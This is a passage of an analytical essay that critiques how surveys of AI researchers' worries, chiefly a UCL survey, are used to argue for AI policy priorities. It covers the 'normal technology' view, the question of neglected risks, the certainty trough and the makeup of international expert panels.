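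Bautista and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in people's attitudes lies between countries. It was only 5% to 7%, with the rest among people who live in the same country. This sounds as if nationality hardly matters, but the figure is easy to misread. For answers with two categories, such as worried or not, the usual formula is

ICC = σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

where σ² is the variance between countries, measured in log-odds, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between countries. An ICC of 5% gives a σ of about 0.42. If 60% of people are worried in an average country, a country one standard deviation above it has 69% and one standard deviation below has 50%. Countries can therefore differ by almost 20 percentage points while 95% of the variation is among neighbours. Some of the difference between countries may also come from timing,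 because the fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026.

Researchers in the same country can differ more than any two national averages do. Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun have both spent years at American universities. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero.

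## What the low share can support in arguments about policy

O'Donovan and colleagues draw a policy conclusion from their survey. They want policymakers and researchers to stop "speculating on future potential risks" and to work together on harms that already worry the public. We can rebuild their argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. About 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry, while many more name misuse, misinformation or jobs.
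2. Researchers therefore see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence.
3. Public debate gives existential risk far more prominence than researchers do, because a few powerful voices dominate it.
4. Policy should follow the concerns that researchers and the public share.
5. So policymakers should work on present harms instead of speculative ones.

The paper never states the fourth premise, but the conclusion depends on it. The first premise is a reasonable rough description of people who publish on AI, but the other three are more doubtful.

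### What "normal technology" means

The term "normal technology" comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They think people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that this doesn't require drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

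Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, because after someone invents a method, companies have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that even self-improving AI would run into these limits, because they lie outside the technology.

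The UCL answers fit part of this view. Nearly a quarter of them are about how people use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor also think that harm arises when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But a researcher can worry about use without accepting the rest of the view. O'Donovan and colleagues cite worries about jobs as evidence that researchers see AI as normal. Yet one sample answer warns that AI "may replace white collar jobs entirely", and Narayanan and Kapoor consider rapid, widespread job losses unlikely. About half of the respondents also called AGI inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues could have tested their interpretation by asking respondents whether they expect AI's effects to be gradual and whether people will be able to control it.

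The most common worry, malicious use, is the hardest to reconcile with the normal view. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) is Kapoor and Narayanan's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about slow economic change but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, so they need a separate argument for calm about misuse. They argue that defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers do if governments invest in defence. A UCL respondent who wrote "malicious use" may agree with either side.

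Some of the survey's closed questions were directly about policy, so the answers to them are better evidence on it. Most respondents wanted advanced models to be open source, and most thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. Both answers fit the normal view, whose proponents fear concentrated power and generally favour making powerful AI widely available. The support for open models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team didn't define "open source" and university researchers have a professional interest in free access to models.

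Two thirds of respondents also agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' real-world effects. Karanam notes that the focus on users in the open-ended answers matches recent calls from techno-optimists to regulate the use of AI but not its development. The responses about responsibility suggest that most researchers would not support that approach. They may worry most about what users do and still want to hold developers accountable.

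### Whether a few voices distort the debate

O'Donovan and colleagues measured what researchers worry about, but not what newspapers print or governments spend time on. Headlines about extinction are easy to find, so it is plausible that existential risk gets more attention from the media than from researchers. Measuring the difference would require counting articles or policy documents.

Showing that coverage is distorted would also require deciding what undistorted coverage looks like. A newspaper that divided its articles about AI worries in proportion to the UCL codes would devote one in 40 to existential risk and one in 27 to hype, which few editors would consider ideal. If it instead followed ESPAI's ratings of which scenarios deserve concern, it would print much more about dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers.

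The paper advises scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in their assessment of a technology. That is sensible for company executives, who may want to advertise how powerful their products are, but researchers have stakes too. Their jobs and grants depend on AI, and those in companies were more likely than academics to think that the public worries too much about its risks. A financial interest can lead someone to exaggerate a danger or play it down, so knowing about the interest doesn't tell us which way to correct for it.

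The paper also makes the more modest recommendation that journalists and policymakers seek out a wider range of researchers. The survey supports this well. No worry came up in more than 11% of answers, and someone who had only heard from company executives would not have guessed how many different worries researchers have.

### From a worry to a priority

One objection to basing policy on shared concerns is that naming a top concern is not the same as estimating its probability, and even a good estimate wouldn't settle how much effort a danger deserves. Airline passengers want someone to check the door seals, even though few would name a faulty seal as their main worry about flying.

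The number of people already working on a problem matters as well. Suppose that each extra person helps less than the one before, so that *x* people working on a problem of importance *B* achieve *B* × ln(*x*). One more person then adds about

*B* / *x*

Suppose 97 people work on AI's present harms and three on extinction, and extinction is only a tenth as important. If the good an extra person does equals a problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it, she would do 1/97, or about 0.010, on present harms and 0.1/3, or about 0.033, on extinction. She would do about three times as much good working on extinction, even though it is less important, because so few people work on it.

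Defenders of the UCL conclusion have two good replies. First, a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it, in which case an extra person would achieve little. Second, it is far from clear which problems are neglected. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the field of AI safety has put speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, while Narayanan and Kapoor find a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. Finding out which problems are neglected would require counting the people and money devoted to each. A survey of worries can't replace that count, because many people spend their careers on problems other than the one that worries them most.

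Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation when it relies on probabilities of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and poker players can work out their odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no past cases to count and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are just as uncertain, and some could make matters worse. This is a serious objection to using ESPAI's 5% median in a cost-benefit analysis, but it is no reason to think the true probability is low.

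Narayanan and Kapoor also argue for treating catastrophic misalignment differently from other dangers because it is "speculative". They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. No measurement could settle in the same way whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

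*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes that we can put some risks in a speculative category and then give them low priority. The asteroid YR4 is a good example for its side. Astronomers kept measuring it even though the risk might turn out to be zero. If the odds had risen, a mission to deflect it would have had to start years before 2032. Delay is safe only if we will learn the answer while there is still time to act on it.

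But Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to prepare for catastrophic risks. Their main strategy, for these and other risks, is resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They want governments to fund research on AI's risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems. O'Donovan and colleagues, who borrow the word "normal" from them, go further and tell policymakers to address present harms "rather than" future ones.

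Policymakers have to choose when protection against one danger increases another. Limiting who may build powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in a few companies. Spreading the models widely would distribute that power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. The choice depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is, and the UCL team didn't ask about either.

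### Skill at building is not skill at forecasting

AI researchers may know more than almost anyone about how AI works without having special insight into its effects on society, just as an engineer who designed car engines in 1910 had no special insight into suburbs or traffic deaths. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and in 2021 published a forecast of AI up to 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecaster is weak evidence about researchers in general, but his case shows that a person can predict a technology well and its social effects badly.

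In Field's survey, the safety researchers knew the arguments about existential risk best but knew less than others about some of the harder ideas in machine learning. If judging existential risk takes both kinds of knowledge, few people in the survey were well placed to do it. Having either kind also doesn't show that someone's past predictions were correct.

Doubts about respondents' expertise weaken appeals to ESPAI's median as much as appeals to the UCL share. Someone who dismisses ESPAI's 5% as guesswork by people with no skill at forecasting can't then cite UCL's 3.4% as expert evidence that the danger is small. Someone who dismisses the UCL respondents as too ignorant of the arguments also can't rely on ESPAI's respondents without checking how well they knew those arguments.

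The UCL team's reply is that it measured perceptions of risk and, as Karanam stresses, doesn't value the answers for "their predictive power". This is a convincing defence of the survey, but it makes the policy conclusion harder to reach, because answers that don't predict anything can't show that present harms will do more damage than future ones.

The argument could still work if it is about democracy instead of expertise. Perhaps governments should attend to what people care about, whether or not those people can predict the future. The paper's appeal to risks "of clear public concern" suggests something like this argument. But then a researcher's worry counts for no more than anyone else's, and the public's fear of extinction counts as well. That fear is common in American polls, at least when a closed question raises the subject. The British survey that the UCL team used for comparison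 can't show whether the British public shares it.

### The certainty trough

O'Donovan and colleagues cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the engineers behind nuclear missile guidance, for the idea that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) asks how intimate knowledge of a technology affects people's confidence in it. He thinks the answer is more complicated than the pattern we might expect, in which insiders trust the technology most and ignorant outsiders fear it.

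MacKenzie's diagram plots uncertainty against social distance from the place where knowledge is made. The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they know about the shortcuts and the arguments. Uncertainty falls to its lowest point, the trough, among people one step away, who are committed to the technology but see only the finished results. It rises again among those who are alienated from the technology or prefer a rival one.

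*The core of the matter* (2022) shows what evidence for such a pattern looks like. It draws on 66 interviews with scientists who study microbes in rock drilled from the seabed and with staff of the drilling programme. The scientists need to know whether a sample was contaminated on the ship. Those who had never sailed on a drilling cruise mostly trusted the samples. Those who had sailed were warier, and those who had helped to organise cruises or set policy were the wariest. One interviewee stopped trusting the samples from a cruise after she saw colleagues handling the rock with bare hands.

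That study sorted people by their distance from the work and compared how much they doubted the results. The UCL paper has no such comparison, and asking people about their main worry doesn't measure how certain they are. Varied answers don't show uncertainty either. If a hundred researchers each held a different worry with complete conviction, their answers would vary widely even though nobody was uncertain.

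The paper's closest measure of distance is where people work. Karanam reports that about the same share of researchers in universities and companies named existential risk. But most company researchers don't work on frontier models either, so this is weak evidence for or against the trough. By contrast, in interviews by Field and colleagues, staff of frontier companies seemed surer of dramatic change than academics did, although the sample was tiny.

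The UCL data would allow a rough test of whether working closely with AI makes people more uncertain about it. In the survey, 75% of respondents said their jobs "mostly" involve AI, 20% said "somewhat" and about 5% said "slightly" or "not at all". Separately, 25% neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable. If closeness to AI increases uncertainty, the "mostly" group should have chosen "neither" more often than the "somewhat" group. These groups have about 3,200 and 850 people, enough to reliably detect a gap of five percentage points. The test would still be crude, because a job can consist entirely of AI and have nothing to do with frontier models, and some people choose "neither" because they don't care.

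Even a clear trough wouldn't show who is right. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes less able than users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, since the same people are often both. This is at least as hard in AI, where an engineer at a frontier company is a producer of the technology but may also be a committed believer in it. If we can classify her after hearing her answer, we can make any result fit the trough.

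### Whose priorities "researchers" stands for

O'Donovan and colleagues expected marginalised groups of researchers to have different priorities, and they found one such difference, between women and men on bias. By the same reasoning, a researcher in Nairobi might have different priorities from one in San Francisco. When a minister at an international summit hears that "AI researchers" worry about misuse, those researchers mostly work in Europe and the United States.

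The overall percentages can hide worries that are common in countries with few respondents. About 7.6% of the respondents who named a country worked in low- and middle-income countries other than China and India. If a fifth of this group had named the same worry and nobody else had, that worry would have been almost twice as common in the group as malicious use was in the whole sample. But it would have appeared in the overall results at about 1.5%, below 30 other codes.

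These respondents were spread over 45 of the survey's 92 countries. They would have nearly half the votes in a body that gave each country one vote, but less than a twelfth in a body that gave each respondent one. Counting researchers favours countries that already have a large AI industry, while counting countries gives a country with three AI researchers as much weight as one with thousands.

International expert bodies face this choice when they recruit. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a representative to the advisory panel for the first full International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the writing. The UN General Assembly chose a different procedure for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it created in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's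 40 members after an open call, with attention to regional and gender balance. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality or an employer.

A random draw of 40 people from the UCL respondents would look very different. About ten would work in the United States, four in the United Kingdom, three in China and three in the 45 smaller countries combined. On average, one or two of the 40 would name existential risk as their main worry, and there is a 25% chance that none would (0.966⁴⁰ ≈ 0.25). A panel that left out existential risk because of an unlucky draw would be badly designed. It has to assess the evidence, so it needs people who know each subject, even if few researchers name that subject as their main worry.

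Nationality is also an imperfect guide to a member's views. A government that nominates an expert can choose one who shares its priorities, and an open call attracts people who already care about the subject. The UN's limit of two members per country prevents Americans from filling a quarter of the seats, but it doesn't ensure that a member from Brazil thinks as most Brazilian researchers do. No survey has included enough Brazilian researchers to check.

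### Agreement without shared fears

Regional differences in concern would matter less if governments could cooperate without fearing the same things. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs, and they have been working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what they agree on. Their argument is about rival camps of experts, but it also applies to countries. A government that fears rogue AI and one that fears only criminals could both want companies to report serious incidents.

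How far this goes depends on the cost of the measure. Put simply, a government has reason to accept one if

*b* + *p* × *L* > *c*

where *b* is the everyday benefit, *p* is how much the government thinks the measure lowers the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss a catastrophe would cause, and *c* is the cost. Incident reporting might have a benefit of 12 and a cost of 10, in which case even a government that puts *p* at zero should agree. A long pause in development might also cost 10 but have an everyday benefit of only 2. If *L* is 1,000, a government that expects the pause to cut the risk by one percentage point should accept it (2 + 10 > 10), and one that expects a tenth of that should refuse (2 + 1 < 10). The numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any figure on *p*. But the comparison shows why overlapping interests can be enough for cheap measures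 with everyday benefits, while costly restrictions need something closer to a shared fear.

Overlapping interests don't guarantee action either. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research already had support both from people who see AI as a normal technology and from people who don't, but that the American federal government had yet to take concrete action on any of them. They blame a political system with too many points where someone can block a decision.
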